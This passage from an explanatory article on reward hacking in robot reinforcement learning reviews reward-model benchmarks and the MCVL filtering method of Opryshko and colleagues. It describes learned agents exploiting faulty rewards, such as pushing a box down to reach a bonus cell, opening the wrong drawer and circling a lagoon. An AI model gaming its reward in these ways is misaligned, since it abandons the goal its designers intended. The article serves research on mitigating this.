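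Scores on this test set only loosely predicted how well the robot would learn. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, success on the robot correlated at 0.40 with how well a reward model ranked attempts and at 0.24 with how well it detected success. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which with 15 points would require a value above about 0.51. The test did identify the original Robometer as poor on the cup task, so it may be useful for rejecting bad reward models even if it can't choose among good ones. The researchers had used the same test set to pick which fine-tuned versions to try on the robot, which may have removed some of the worst ones.

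RoboReward's developers had found a much higher correlation, 0.83, but only across versions of a single model.

### Rejecting experience that changes the goal

Another approach accepts that the reward has flaws and tries to stop the policy from learning to exploit them, usually by keeping it close to a policy that people trust. In the drawer experiments this only delayed the problem, since wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point.

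In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) examined the same approach in four small grid worlds. They looked for a penalty strength that would favour the intended policy over both the starting policy and one that exploits the reward. Often there wasn't one, and in a world called Rocks and Diamonds they found none for any of ten training runs.

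Their own method, MCVL, leaves the policy free to move but filters what it learns from. It first learns from a set of experience that contains no reward hacking. From this it builds a reward model R̂(s, a), which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the return from then on. It then examines each new step of experience:

1. If the observed reward is close to R̂'s prediction, the program accepts the step.
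2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner. One trains for a while with the new step and the other without it.
3. It estimates the return of both resulting policies, using the current R̂ and Q:

   R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

4. If the policy that used the new step has a lower estimate, the program discards the step and restarts the episode.

For example, in one grid world an agent should move a box upward, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives an extra reward of 5. The agent has to push the box down to collect this reward repeatedly. When the agent first finds the cell, the program predicts that learning from this reward would produce a policy that pushes the box down. R̂ and Q still reflect earlier experience, in which moving the box up earned reward, so this policy gets a lower estimate and the program discards the step.

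The method comes with a guarantee. If the estimates are within ε of the true return, accepting a step can make the resulting policy worse by at most 2ε. This applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up. When the program knows the dynamics exactly, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in R̂ and Q compared with the intended reward. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 63.4ε_R + 0.37ε_Q. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε_R is 0.01 and ε_Q is 1, then ε is about 1, which is small compared with a maximum return of 100. But if R̂ gives 1 to opening the wrong drawer and the intended reward is 0, ε_R is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

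Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in the four grid worlds and on three simulated robots to which they had added false rewards. For instance, an arm got a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards in every task, while MCVL performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. On the simulated robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary learners.

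Much of this protection came from the clean starting data. Training without the filter, on a reward model fitted only to that data, matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter mattered where that model had errors. It also had an advantage in most of the tests, because the program predicted each policy's behaviour using the true dynamics instead of a learned model.

None of these tests involved a visual reward model, and the drawer task would be difficult for MCVL. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent of attempts, so someone would have to find those attempts and remove them from the starting data. Otherwise R̂ would learn Robometer's high scores for them, and MCVL would accept more such attempts. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the boat race as an example. If R̂ has already learned to score hitting targets highly, MCVL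 has no basis for rejecting a policy that circles the lagoon.
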